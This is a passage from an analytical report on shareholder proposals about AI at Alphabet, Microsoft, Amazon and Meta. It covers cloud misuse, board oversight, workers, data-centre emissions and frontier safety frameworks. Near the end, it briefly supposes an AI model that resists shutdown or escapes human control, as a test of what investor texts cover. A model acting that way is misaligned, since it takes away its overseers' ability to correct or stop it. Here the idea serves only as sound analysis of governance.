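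The objection is sound for software that runs on a customer's own machines. If an army installs a Microsoft database on servers in a bunker, Microsoft has no practical way to see how the army uses it. Microsoft can only decide whether to sell the software.

Cloud providers' limited view of what customers do is partly a choice. Providers could often inspect customers' files, unless the customers had encrypted the data with their own keys. But hospitals, banks and newspapers rent the same servers, and a company that searched all their files for signs of abuse would itself be conducting mass surveillance. The filers can't easily dismiss this concern, since Alphabet's ballot listed the proposal on government use as a report on customer data privacy.

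According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, investigators used only the company's own business data to examine the Israeli military's use of its services. They found evidence about the military's consumption of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, and Microsoft concluded from this that some of the use broke its terms. A cloud company can therefore find signs of misuse without reading a customer's data.

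Those signs are easier to recognise when someone has already described the misuse. A large storage bill could come from intercepted phone calls, drone footage or ordinary backups. The filers say the Israeli military has at least 635 active subscriptions with Microsoft, and most might look unremarkable. Microsoft found the evidence only after The Guardian, drawing partly on information that Microsoft says it couldn't access, had reported what to look for. The case is good evidence that Microsoft can check a specific allegation, but not that it can discover misuse by itself.

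A company also has sources of information besides its servers. It knows who its customers are and can ask what they will use the service for. It can then refuse to sell a sensitive product to a high-risk customer, as Microsoft says it does in some countries. Its engineers and sales staff may know more. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says that Microsoft employees had been raising the same risks since 2024, before journalists documented them. In 2025 Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests over Gaza, which may have discouraged others from speaking up. Staff can now report concerns anonymously through the new portal.

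The objection doesn't apply to Google's advertising, because Google runs the system that chooses the audience. Google may not know every user's ethnicity or religion, which makes discrimination harder to measure, but it could run sample advertisements and compare who sees them.

Even if a company can't see what its customers do, that is a poor reason to refuse the report. Microsoft's filers asked how well its checks detect misuse. If Microsoft can't monitor software on an army's own servers, it would need to say so in an honest report and explain why it is still willing to sell the software.

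## Proposals on board oversight, workers and energy

Shareholders have also asked which directors are responsible for AI, how it affects employees, and how new data centres fit with the companies' earlier climate promises. Support for these proposals has ranged from 0.001% at Amazon to 43.3% at Netflix, a wide enough spread to give some idea of what investors will back.

### The charter of Alphabet's audit committee

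In 2023 Harrington Investments asked Alphabet for an outside review of its audit committee's role in overseeing risks to "public well-being", of which AI was only one. PRI reprinted the request in *Performance Review of Audit and Compliance Committee at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

After twice asking Alphabet for reports on its algorithms, Trillium Asset Management went further in 2024 and proposed changing the committee's charter, which lists its duties. The PRI text would make the committee responsible for Alphabet's AI activities and for making sure that managers fully carried out the company's AI Principles. The supporting statement, in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), argued that diversified shareholders could bear the cost of Alphabet's AI elsewhere in their portfolios. It also said that investors couldn't tell how the board settled conflicts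 between those principles and its financial goals.

| Year | Request about the audit committee | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Outside review of how it oversees risks to the public | 8.4% |
| 2024 | Add AI activities and the AI Principles to its charter | 7.4% |
| 2025 | None on the ballot | – |
| 2026 | Add responsible AI and risks to human rights to its charter | 3.7% |

The 2026 version came from the Canadian non-profit SHARE, the American asset manager Parnassus and the Danish pension fund PFA. Their new complaint was that in October 2025 Alphabet had removed wording on civil and human rights that it added to the audit committee's charter in 2020. Alphabet also set up a Risk and Compliance Committee as part of a $500 million settlement with shareholders who had sued over its antitrust problems. Alphabet (2026) describes the new committee as a specialised group for regulatory and operational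 risks.

Alphabet's board replied that all the directors and three committees oversaw AI, and that leaving specific duties out of the charters kept them "nimble and flexible". SHARE answered that splitting the work among three committees leaves nobody clearly accountable, and that naming AI in a charter wouldn't stop directors from reacting to new risks. It pointed to Microsoft and Meta, whose committee charters already cover AI.

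Their disagreement would matter in practice if an Alphabet model caused serious harm. An investor such as Railpen would want to know which director to vote against, and Alphabet could currently answer that the whole board was responsible.

SHARE's case has a weak point, though. The human rights wording was still in the charter when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, yet SHARE complained that shareholders couldn't tell whether the board knew about the change. Several of the fines and settlements in SHARE's letter also concern competition or older privacy failures. Three cases do involve AI: a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant recorded private conversations, settlements with families who had said Character.AI's chatbots harmed their children, and a €250 million French fine for breaching an agreement on the use of copyrighted content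 to train Google's Bard chatbot.

### Why so few investors voted for it

Glass Lewis thinks investors increasingly expect directors to oversee AI but are reluctant to tell a board how to do it unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It adds that some investors may have worried about overloading audit committees, which oversee a growing number of risks.

SHARE had tried to answer that objection before the vote by citing Glass Lewis's own research. Almost half of the US investors who responded to a 2026 survey said that a committee charter or similar document should set out the board's oversight of AI. Glass Lewis also found that 63% of the 100 largest US companies had assigned this oversight to a specific committee, usually the audit or technology committee. Yet only about a tenth of outside votes at Alphabet supported the proposal.

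The survey and the vote are compatible because a survey counts each respondent once, whereas a vote counts shares, and the largest managers rarely support proposals of this kind. An investor could also want AI oversight in a committee charter but not in this one, since Alphabet had just created another committee for risk. SHARE seems to have recognized this problem, as by the end of its letter it was asking for AI oversight in "relevant committee charters", a looser request than the one on the ballot.

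The worry about overloading the audit committee is less convincing at Alphabet. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the same three directors sit on both committees and Roger Ferguson chairs both, so moving AI oversight from one to the other would not have reduced anyone's workload.

### The AFL-CIO's requests, from Netflix to Amazon

The AFL-CIO, the American union federation, started filing AI proposals in the 2024 season, after Hollywood actors and writers went on strike partly over AI. It asked Apple, Netflix, Warner Bros., Comcast and Disney to report on their use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines. It settled with Disney and Comcast, and shareholders voted on the proposal at the other three.

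The proposal won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. Hudson (2024), in *Shareholders Prod Big Tech, Entertainment Giants Over AI Risks*, called Apple's result unusually strong for a new request. The highest vote for any AI proposal at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta has been 36.2%, for the training data report proposal at Microsoft later that year.

The AFL-CIO asked Amazon to create a board committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI. Under the PRI text, the committee could meet employees, customers and suppliers and hire its own experts. The federation's evidence included a recruitment tool that Amazon reportedly scrapped in 2018 because it had learned to favor men, and reports that the Alexa voice assistant had said the 2020 presidential election was stolen.

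Isaiah Thomas, who said he had worked in an Amazon warehouse in Alabama, presented the proposal at the May 2024 meeting. He told shareholders that an algorithm set the pace of work and that workers faced discipline if they fell behind, according to 404 Media. The proposal let directors decide whether to meet any workers, so it did little to guarantee that they would hear such complaints. It received 9.7% of the vote.

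The same federation won more than four times as much support at Netflix as at Amazon in the same season. Differences between the companies probably explain part of the gap, since AI had just been at the centre of a strike in Netflix's industry. But the Amazon proposal, which requested a committee rather than a report, was also more intrusive, and Glass Lewis opposed it, having supported the reports at Apple and Netflix.

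In 2025 the AFL-CIO submitted a milder proposal to Amazon, based on much the same evidence as its earlier one. It asked for an outside assessment of how the board and its committees oversee AI's risks to human rights, and received 10.3% support, according to PRI. Support for the average social or environmental proposal fell by about a quarter. A similar fall would have left this one with a little over 7%, so the milder request may have helped.

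Alphabet's results fit that explanation less well. Between 2023 and 2024 the request to Alphabet went from a review of the audit committee to a change in its charter, yet support fell by only an eighth, a smaller drop than the market average. The comparison is loose because the two requests also differed in subject. Still, neither company's shareholders gave much more than 10% support to any proposal on board oversight of AI, however mild the wording. Glass Lewis's explanation probably accounts for some of the opposition, but many investors may not see board structure as the problem.

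### A workers' council at Amazon

The most ambitious request on behalf of workers came in 2026, when a shareholder proposal asked Amazon to set up an independent advisory council on AI and automation (United for Respect, 2026). Hourly warehouse staff and other frontline workers would make up most of the council, alongside experts in civil rights, safety and technology ethics. The council would review the systems Amazon uses to hire, schedule, pay, discipline and dismiss people.

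A council like this could tell directors things that an outside consultant might miss, such as whether a scheduling program leaves people enough time to walk to the toilet. It would be advisory, so Amazon could reject its recommendations.

The filers' financial case was uneven. They cited annual staff turnover of 150%, which they said cost shareholders about $8 billion a year. That is a serious expense, and harsher automated management could increase it, but the estimate dates from 2022. They also took a 5.6% one-day fall in Amazon's shares in February 2026 as a sign of concern about AI-driven restructuring. A likelier reason is that Amazon had just announced $200 billion of capital spending, far more than analysts expected.

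The proposal won only 0.001% of the vote, mainly because it wasn't on the printed ballot. Joan Morris, an Amazon warehouse worker in Georgia, raised it from the floor of the meeting, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* (2026).

A 2025 proposal for an independent audit of working conditions is a better guide to investors' interest in warehouse workers. It won 22% of the vote, the most of any shareholder proposal at Amazon that year (GeekWire, 2025). A similar request won 44% in 2022. The proposal for a workers' council would probably have won far more than 0.001% if it had been printed, though its detailed rules on membership would have put off investors who dislike prescriptive requests.

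### Climate goals and the power that AI needs

The climate proposals ask companies to reconcile their climate commitments with their data centre expansion. Amazon, for example, has promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2040 but is building data centres that use large amounts of electricity. Former employees linked to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice filed a proposal in 2025 asking the company to report on how it would keep this promise "given the massively growing energy demand" from AI. Amazon tried to keep the proposal off the ballot but failed.

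As You Sow, Trillium, Mercy Investment Services and Presbyterian Life & Witness filed proposals with the same wording at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2026.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Meta | – | 6.9% |

Excluding the founders' votes, support in 2026 was about a fifth at each company. ICCR's higher figure for Amazon in 2025, 23.2%, also excludes the founder's shares.

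As You Sow's *Vote Yes* (2026) gives the fullest argument for the proposal. Its main evidence is that Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose by nearly 40% between 2022 and 2024. This is a "location-based" figure, which counts the pollution from the power grids Amazon uses. Amazon mainly reports "market-based" emissions, which are lower because they credit the company for renewable energy it has paid for, sometimes in distant regions.

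In Indiana, a utility is building gas plants specifically to supply an Amazon data centre. Amazon can buy certificates from wind farms elsewhere and report that renewable energy matches all its electricity use, but the gas plants will still pollute. The location-based figure is therefore a better measure of what AI adds to local emissions. However, it covers all of Amazon's electricity use, including warehouses and offices, so AI is not responsible for the whole 40%.

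As You Sow also cites an estimate that 68% of Amazon's certificates add no new renewable power to the grid. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, which campaigned for the 2025 proposal.

Amazon's board replied that the company's carbon intensity, its emissions per unit of business, had fallen by 4% while the business grew by 11%. If both figures use the same measure of business, total emissions rose by more than 6% (1.11 × 0.96 = 1.066). The board didn't explain in its reply how Amazon will get from rising emissions to net zero in 14 years. Amazon also plans to use small nuclear reactors, but As You Sow notes that the first ones aren't due until the early 2030s and that Amazon has given no clear timetable or target for them.

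Alphabet and Meta replied more briefly that they already publish relevant climate information. According to Raimonde, Amazon pointed out after its vote that support had fallen since 2025.

The filers also argue on business grounds that a company may find it easier to get permission to build if it can show where its clean power will come from. Local opposition led to the cancellation of 25 large data centre projects across the industry in 2025, and the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected one of Amazon's.

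Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that technology companies should commit to powering their data centres without new fossil fuel plants. The proposal requests much less. Amazon could satisfy it with a candid report saying it will burn more gas until 2035 and cut emissions sharply afterwards. A report with dates and quantities would still give investors something to check each year and make it harder for Amazon to miss the goal unnoticed.

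Some opponents of climate targets want similar information. At the same Amazon meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center presented a proposal for a report on what the company's climate commitments cost. A proper plan for reaching net zero would also have to estimate those costs.

### Which features go with high support

Netflix, Apple and Amazon have no founder who controls the vote, so their results are roughly comparable.

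| Company and year | What the company would have to do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43.3% |
| Apple, 2024 | The same | 37.5% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Explain how it will meet its climate goals | 20.1% |
| Amazon, 2026 | The same | 18.4% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Commission a review of the board's oversight of AI | 10.3% |
| Amazon, 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | 9.7% |

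Requests for disclosure win more support than requests for action. Cavé and colleagues found the same pattern among 23 AI proposals from 2023 and the first half of 2024. A fund manager can support a report without judging whether a new committee would work, and a company can produce one without reorganising itself. But disclosure doesn't guarantee strong support. The proposed review of Amazon's board would also have produced a public document, and it won barely 10% of the vote.

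Proposals seem to win more support when there is a measurable target. At Amazon's 2025 meeting, the climate report won almost twice as much support as the board review. Investors could compare Amazon's emissions with its 2040 goal, but they had no similar figure for how well its directors oversee human rights. Interest in climate can't explain the whole gap, because another proposal about Amazon's emissions won only 14% at the same meeting. A target isn't essential, since the requests at Apple and Netflix had none. Those requests asked for basic facts about AI, which many investors were only beginning to examine.

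Only weak evidence suggests that proposals win more votes when a company lags its peers. SHARE showed that most large companies had already assigned AI to a committee, but its proposal won less support than the one in 2024. As You Sow urged Amazon to catch up with Alphabet, which it praised for aiming to halve its emissions by 2030 and for funding enough wind, solar and storage to power a new data centre in Minnesota. Yet Alphabet's outside shareholders supported the climate proposal about as strongly as Amazon's did.

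## Whether the companies changed anything

No AI proposal is known to have passed at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. A 2024 proposal asking Microsoft for a report on training data came closest, with 36.2% of the vote. Glass Lewis found no AI proposal with more than 18.4% support at the other three companies in 2026. Investors can still get concessions without winning a vote, either by settling with the company beforehand or after a large minority votes against the board.

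The table lists the company actions for which investors have the best claim to some credit. A strong grade means the company acted as part of a deal with shareholders or said it was responding to them. A moderate grade means the action closely matches an earlier request, and a weak grade means only that it came after one.

| Date | What the company did | What else could explain it | Evidence that shareholders mattered |
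|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2024 | Disney and Comcast agreed to disclose more about their use of AI | Hollywood strikes partly over AI | Strong |
| May 2024 | Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report | An earlier promise, and pressure from the White House | Weak |
| September 2025 | Microsoft stopped some services to an Israeli military unit | Press reports and staff protests | Weak |
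| October 2025 | Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance | Antitrust problems | Strong, but not about AI |
| 2026 season | CVS Health and Equifax agreed to disclose more about AI | Growing worry about AI and cyberattacks | Strong |
| June 2026 | Microsoft promised stricter human rights checks on security work | Its own investigation, and a complaint in Ireland | Moderate |
| September 2026 | Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholder proposals through 2027 | None obvious | Strong, but not about AI |

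The table omits Amazon and Meta because neither is known to have made a concession on AI. It also omits changes for the worse. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and Alphabet removed human rights wording from its audit committee's charter that October. Shareholders were pressing Alphabet on those subjects at the time.

### Deals in return for withdrawal

When a filer withdraws a proposal in exchange for a promise, the proposal almost certainly prompted the promise, although the company may have been planning something similar. Two of the deals in ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026) concern AI. CVS Health, an American pharmacy and insurance company, agreed with Open MIC to disclose more about AI and to take steps to ensure that its board knows enough about AI and cybersecurity. Equifax, which sells credit records, agreed to disclose the risks and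 opportunities of its AI, including the effects on people.

Such agreements are common. In 2026 companies reached agreements on 51 of the 181 proposals that ICCR's members filed on subjects other than corporate governance, or 28%. The equivalent figure in ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2025) was 23%. None of the AI agreements that ICCR featured in either year was with Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, but ICCR describes only a selection, so there may have been some with these companies.

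Alphabet and Meta have little reason to settle with shareholders, since their founders can defeat any proposal. Microsoft has no such protection, and it settled with the National Legal and Policy Center over shareholders' right to file proposals. The settlement didn't require Microsoft to change its products.

### Microsoft's transparency report

In *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, Microsoft traced its transparency report to a commitment it had made in July 2023, though the timing might suggest a response to shareholders. Arjuna Capital and its partners announced their misinformation proposal on 12 July 2023, it won 21.2% of the vote in December, and the report came out five months later.

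Microsoft had already committed to "an annual AI transparency report" in *Governing AI* (2023), dated 25 May. Open MIC's *Microsoft Investors Demand Answers on Misinformation and Disinformation Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced the proposal 48 days later. Microsoft wrote that its plan was partly a response to a White House call for AI companies to make safety commitments. The proposal therefore can't explain why Microsoft decided to publish a report, unless the filers had been pressing for one in private.

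Shareholders may have influenced the content of Microsoft's report. Open MIC acknowledged that Microsoft didn't present the report as a response to the proposal, but found several passages on subjects the filers had raised. It singled out a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability. Microsoft's image generator produced harmful content in 12% of NewsGuard's test scenarios, and Microsoft cut this to 3.6% by adjusting the safety settings. The filers had wanted figures of this kind, but there is no evidence that they prompted the test. Microsoft also reported that employees had flagged more than 300 sensitive uses of its products in 2023, but didn't say what the dangers were or how many of the concerns its managers had upheld.

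### Microsoft's Israeli military customer

The timing is more consistent with shareholder influence in the case of Microsoft's services to the Israeli military. Shareholders filed their proposal in July 2025, and Microsoft stopped some of those services in September. But it began its second investigation only after The Guardian reported in August on the surveillance of Palestinians.

Workers, former employees and activists were also protesting, and that August they set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had asked the FBI for help tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza". The company evidently took the protests seriously, though that doesn't prove they affected its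 decision. The Guardian's article is the best explanation for the decision because it contained the specific allegation that Microsoft went on to investigate.

Shareholders have a better claim to some credit for a later change at Microsoft. In December 2025 their proposal on customer misuse won 26.3% of the vote. Six months later Microsoft announced that it would tighten its human rights checks on work with national security agencies, which is close to what the proposal was about, according to a German news report, *Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026). But Microsoft had by then completed its own investigation and also faced the Irish complaint over the Palestinian data, so it might have done the same without a proposal.

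### Board committees

Alphabet's committee on risk and compliance is the clearest board change at any of the four companies. Shareholders brought it about through an antitrust lawsuit, not through a proposal or vote on AI. It isn't clear what prompted Microsoft and Meta to add AI to their committee charters.

### Research on whether engagement works

Researchers have studied investor pressure over climate much more than over AI. Norges Bank Investment Management's *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025) assesses the fund's talks with 59 companies that had no credible net-zero target when the talks began, between October 2021 and mid-2024. By May 2025, 17% of them had set a science-based target, meaning one that was approved by an outside body, the Science Based Targets initiative, or that would cut emissions by at least 90% by 2050.

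The fund compared these companies with two kinds of control group, both made up of companies it had not pressed. For the first, it paired each of the 59 with a company of similar size and emissions in the same industry and country. The fund selects companies for talks mainly by their share of the portfolio's emissions, so for the second group it took companies that had just missed the cut-off. It counted this second group from three different dates.

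| Group | Companies | Share that set a target |
|---|---|---|
| In talks with the fund | 59 | 17% |
| Matched companies | 59 | 7% |
| Just below the cut-off, from October 2021 | 55 | 16% |
| Just below the cut-off, from January 2023 | 48 | 4% |
| Just below the cut-off, from April 2023 | 46 | 2% |

The result for the 55 companies below the cut-off depends almost entirely on the starting date, because seven of them set targets before 2023. Counting from October 2021 biases the comparison against the fund, because it gives these companies more than three and a half years to act, while the fund had been talking to its own companies for just over two years on average. Counting from April 2023 evens out the average time but biases the comparison in the fund's favor. It excludes the early period, when targets were common, for the companies below the cut-off, but the fund was already in talks with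 26 of its 59 companies by the end of that period, 12 of them since October 2021, and their early targets still count.

The matched pairs are the best comparison because both companies in a pair start from the same date. Ten of the fund's companies set targets, compared with four of the matched companies. If the talks had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. Other investors may also have contributed. Climate Action 100+, a large investor coalition, was pressing 17% of the fund's companies but only 7% of the matched ones.

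The fund acknowledges that it can't separate its own influence from that of regulators, competitors and other investors. It also had too little data to say whether emissions fell. Norges Bank Investment Management later said publicly that the difference "held across control groups". This is true, but in one case the difference is only one percentage point.

The fund's staff also rated how well they had met their objectives in climate talks. They reported at least partial success with 83% of objectives that involved conveying a view, but only 22% of those that sought a new policy or target. Success was lowest at technology companies, at 29% across all types of objective, compared with 54% to 68% in other sectors. These ratings are self-assessed and concern climate, but they give no reason to expect technology companies to be easier to persuade about AI.

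The academic studies that the fund cites are broadly favourable to engagement. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) found that successful engagements were followed by unusually good share returns. Barko, Cremers and Renneboog (2022) found that companies' ratings on environmental and social conduct improved after investors approached them, and Hoepner and colleagues (2024) found a lower risk of large losses. All three studies appeared in peer-reviewed journals. A working paper by Derrien and colleagues (2024) found that talks about climate risk led more companies to set science-based targets and disclose more. It also found that emissions fell in the companies' own operations and purchased energy, but not among their suppliers and customers.

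Better returns and ratings are only indirect signs of change, because well-run companies may be more willing to agree to investors' requests and may also do better afterwards for other reasons. The fund and the University of Zürich surveyed companies in the fund's portfolio about risks to nature and received nearly 400 replies. Among companies that investors had approached on the subject, over half said the contact had influenced their decisions, but they had an obvious reason to please a large shareholder.

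There is less evidence on whether companies act after proposals that fail. Norges Bank Investment Management says that support for non-binding proposals can prompt boards to act, especially when support is high. Open MIC says that votes as low as 10% often do so. Neither gives figures to support this, and both want their votes to matter. Microsoft's history suggests that the level of support matters. In 2021, 78% of votes backed Arjuna's proposal on sexual harassment, and about a year later the company published a 50-page report in response, according to Business Wire (2022). None of the AI proposals has come close to that level of support.

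Raimonde gives two examples of successful governance campaigns. FedEx reviewed its policies on executive severance pay, and Netflix began requiring its directors to stand for election every year. A board can make either change by rewriting a document, whereas a promise to cut emissions or hold back a risky model affects the whole business.

### A campaign group that gave up

Investors for Paris Compliance, which spent five years trying to hold Canadian banks and large polluters to their net-zero promises, announced in 2026 that it was closing. In its final report, which Raimonde quotes, the group concluded that holding companies to account through investors "only works at the margins". One of its advisers, Renaud Gignac, said that big companies were hard to budge and that there had "even been setbacks", according to paNOW's *Climate advocacy group calls out financial watchdogs on ‘voluntary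 approach’ failures* (2026). The group now wants financial regulators to take over.

This judgement comes from people who tried it and had good reason to want it to work. But they had no control group, so they can't show what the companies would have done if left alone. Carbon Tracker, a climate research group, responded that investors' influence should be looked for in companies' capital spending, where it is most visible, rather than at annual meetings.

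The group's experience is consistent with the Norwegian fund's study. Even if the fund's talks caused the whole gap between the matched pairs, their effect was marginal, producing six extra targets among 59 companies and leaving 49 companies with none. The fund may also be making less effort than before. A Norwegian environmental group accused it in May 2026 of retreating from active engagement on climate, Reuters reported.

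### Where the frontier safety frameworks came from

All four companies now have a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The public record suggests that the main outside pressure to write these documents came from governments.

Microsoft's process began in July 2023, when the company endorsed voluntary commitments drawn up by the Biden administration and added several of its own. Microsoft (2023) promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model and to have independent experts test such models for dangerous capabilities before release. Later that year, the British government asked leading developers for their safety policies ahead of its summit at Bletchley Park. Microsoft replied that many of the nine areas the government had asked about related to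 the July commitments.

The companies' safety frameworks followed a timetable set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among 16 companies that promised governments there that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Google had released its first version a few days before Seoul, and the other three published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris meeting. California's SB 53 can't explain those first versions, because the governor signed it only in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a framework, so they can no longer simply withdraw theirs.

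Investors had little visible part in the companies' safety commitments. In August 2023, a month after Microsoft had promised its safety plans, Norway's fund asked for additional controls on AI that poses particularly severe risks. The AI proposals that shareholders voted on in 2023 and 2024 dealt mostly with misinformation, training data, advertising and board oversight, and none is known to have asked for a frontier safety framework. The fund sent its view to the boards of 60 of its largest holdings in 2023, and a director may have raised it when a company was deciding what to promise in Seoul, but neither the fund nor the companies have said publicly that this happened.

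## Whether the texts cover catastrophic risk

No shareholder proposal or published investor expectation is known to have asked Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta to deal with catastrophic risk by name. Several are worded broadly enough to cover it. The companies' own frontier safety frameworks are more explicit. All four name chemical or biological weapons, and Google's also covers models that escape human control.

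A text gets the middle grade, "general words", if an investor could reasonably cite it against a company that never tested whether its models could help with biological weapons, or that kept training a model after it had resisted shutdown.

### Investors' expectations and guides

| Text | Deciding words or request | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund, 2023 view on AI | "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes" | General words |
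| Norway's fund, consumer expectations | "additional controls and appropriate safeguards" for such AI | General words |
| Legal & General | High-risk systems "should consider third-party assessments" | General words |
| Railpen, voting policy | "egregious social impact" | General words |
| San Francisco pension fund | Strong internal rules that include ethical considerations | General words, barely |
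| Vermont pension commission | Responsible development, and disclosure of board oversight | General words, barely |
| EOS at Federated Hermes | Explain algorithms, give users choices, eliminate unintended bias | Absent |
| Folketrygdfondet | Nothing on AI | Absent |
| World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition | Impact assessments, especially on human rights and in high-risk uses | General words |
| SHARE's briefing | Processes to identify and reduce risks from developing or using AI | General words |
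| CSIRO and Alphinity's toolkit | Closer examination of specific risks at companies that warrant it | General words |

The middle grade covers very different levels of protection. Norway's fund wants extra controls while a company is still developing a dangerous system. San Francisco's pension fund wants internal rules that include some ethics, which a company could write without considering what its models can do. Railpen's phrase covers harm of any size, but only after the harm has occurred.

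One phrase in SHARE's briefing, "Control of technologies", could refer to people losing control of AI. Makinde and Lee don't explain it, but they list it between intellectual property and economic productivity in a table of factors that could affect whole economies, which suggests they meant which companies or countries control the technology. The grade is therefore based on their advice to ask about risk management, which is broad enough to include a dangerous model but doesn't specifically mention one.

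### Two readings of the Norwegian fund's view

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho come closest to naming catastrophic risk. They ask for "effective human oversight and control" and for additional controls on AI that can pose particularly severe risks.

On a broad reading, these requests cover the worst cases. A model that helps someone start a pandemic poses a severe risk to people and society, and a model that evades shutdown is no longer under effective human control. The fund also wants companies to explain how their systems "align with human values and intent", which is close to how researchers who study loss of control define their field. It also mentions the idea of an international oversight body. OpenAI's leaders had proposed one three months earlier, in May 2023, to inspect projects that might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

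A narrower reading fits the surrounding sentences better. Human oversight appears in the same sentence as privacy, security and non-discrimination. Alongside those terms, it usually means that a person can check or reverse a machine's decision, such as a refused loan. The fund treats severe risks to "business outcomes" the same as severe risks to people, so a trading program that could bankrupt a bank would qualify. It doesn't mention superintelligence. The harms it names are present-day ones, and it asks for particular care over vulnerable people such as children.

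The words can fairly be read broadly, so the view gets the middle grade. If Google kept training a model that had resisted shutdown, the fund could write to Alphabet's board and cite its published position. The narrower reading better matches what the fund has done so far. The subjects it chose to pursue with companies in 2023 were children online, health care and board oversight.

### Shareholder proposals

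The next table grades the request in each family of proposals separately from the filers' main arguments for it.

| Proposals | Deciding words or subject of the request | Request | Filers' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation report: Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet | "misinformation and disinformation disseminated or generated via generative Artificial Intelligence" | Absent | Absent |
| Misinformation assessment: Alphabet, 2026 | "mitigate the proliferation of false information" | Absent | Absent |
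| Training data: Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet | "unethical or improper usage of external data" | Absent | Absent |
| Bias in generative AI: Alphabet | "bias against religion (including religious views) or political views" | Absent | Absent |
| Targeted advertising: Alphabet | Human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | Absent | Absent |
| Facial recognition and customer checks: Amazon | Customers' use of certain technologies | Absent | Absent |
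| Government customers: Alphabet, 2026 | "facilitating surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" | Absent | Absent |
| Data centres abroad: Microsoft | Human rights risks in the host country | Absent | Absent |
| Human rights due diligence: Microsoft | "customer misuse" of AI and cloud services | General words | Absent |
| AI Principles in a committee charter: Alphabet, 2024 | "overseeing Alphabet's artificial intelligence activities" | General words | General words |
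| AI in the audit committee's charter: Alphabet, 2026 | "AI-related risks that may impact the human rights of users" | General words | General words |
| Board committee or review of oversight: Amazon | AI's risks to human rights | General words | Absent |
| Responsible AI: Amazon, excluded in 2026 | "alignment of Amazon's sale and deployment of artificial intelligence" with its own approach | General words | Absent |
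| Workers' council: Amazon, 2026 | "development and deployment of artificial intelligence" | General words, barely | Absent |
| Climate goals: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | "massively growing energy demand" | Absent | Absent |
| AI spending: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, for 2027 | "return on investment" | Absent | Absent |

Most of these texts are easy to grade. Meta could have fully answered the misinformation request, quoted in Fortune (2024), without mentioning a catastrophic risk such as a deadly virus. The proposal on bias, which won 0.46% of the vote according to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*, was even narrower. In the proposal on government customers, "targeting" could include choosing whom to bomb. That would be a grave harm, but the filers' description of the report they wanted, published in ImpactAlpha, covers operational, reputational, regulatory and legal risks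 to Alphabet.

The broadest request was Trillium's at Alphabet in 2024, which covered all the company's AI activities and its AI Principles. One of those principles was that AI should "be built and tested for safety", and a committee overseeing it could hardly have ignored a model that helped with biological weapons. Trillium's supporting statement, which PRI reprints, raised concerns about "negative externalities", meaning harms to outsiders. An engineered pandemic would be an extreme case, but Trillium's examples were much milder: a chatbot that gives life advice, an erratic link between Bard and users' email, and doubts about compliance with child protection law.

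The 2026 version at Alphabet covers AI risks to human rights, which means it covers mass death, since the right to life is a human right. The filers also warned of "new unforeseen risks to the human rights of billions" of people, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. A risk to that many people is catastrophic in scale, but the filers didn't say what might happen to them. The Amazon board proposals are in the middle grade for the same reason.

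The due diligence proposal at Microsoft covers customers' misuse of its AI to violate human rights, which would include a terrorist group paying for the AI and using it to design a pathogen. The request wouldn't apply if a Microsoft model escaped its developers' control without anyone's help, because no customer would have misused it. The filers' examples, as given by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, are about surveillance, war and immigration enforcement.

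Amazon's excluded proposal, which never went to a vote, asked for a public report on whether the company's sales of AI and cloud technology match its Responsible AI Approach (PRI, *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*). One of the approach's eight priorities is safety, which the filers summarised as preventing "harmful system output and misuse" (IPJC, 2026). Amazon would therefore have had to consider whether its products could do serious harm. But the filers' complaint was that Amazon sells to customers who violate people's rights, so a report on those contracts would probably have satisfied them.

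The workers' council proposal barely reaches the middle grade. United for Respect wanted the council to review AI "across Amazon's operations", wording that would allow it to ask how Amazon tests its most capable models. But the council's members, mostly warehouse staff, would have had little reason to start with that question.

### "Existential" headlines and narrower requests

Investors and campaigners have used the language of catastrophe, but usually for something smaller or for something they didn't ask a company to address.

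Open MIC's article *'Existential Risks'* covers the stream of AI proposals, including those at Alphabet and Meta on misinformation. Investors asked Alphabet for a report on false content, though the headline alone might suggest they had asked how it would prevent human extinction.

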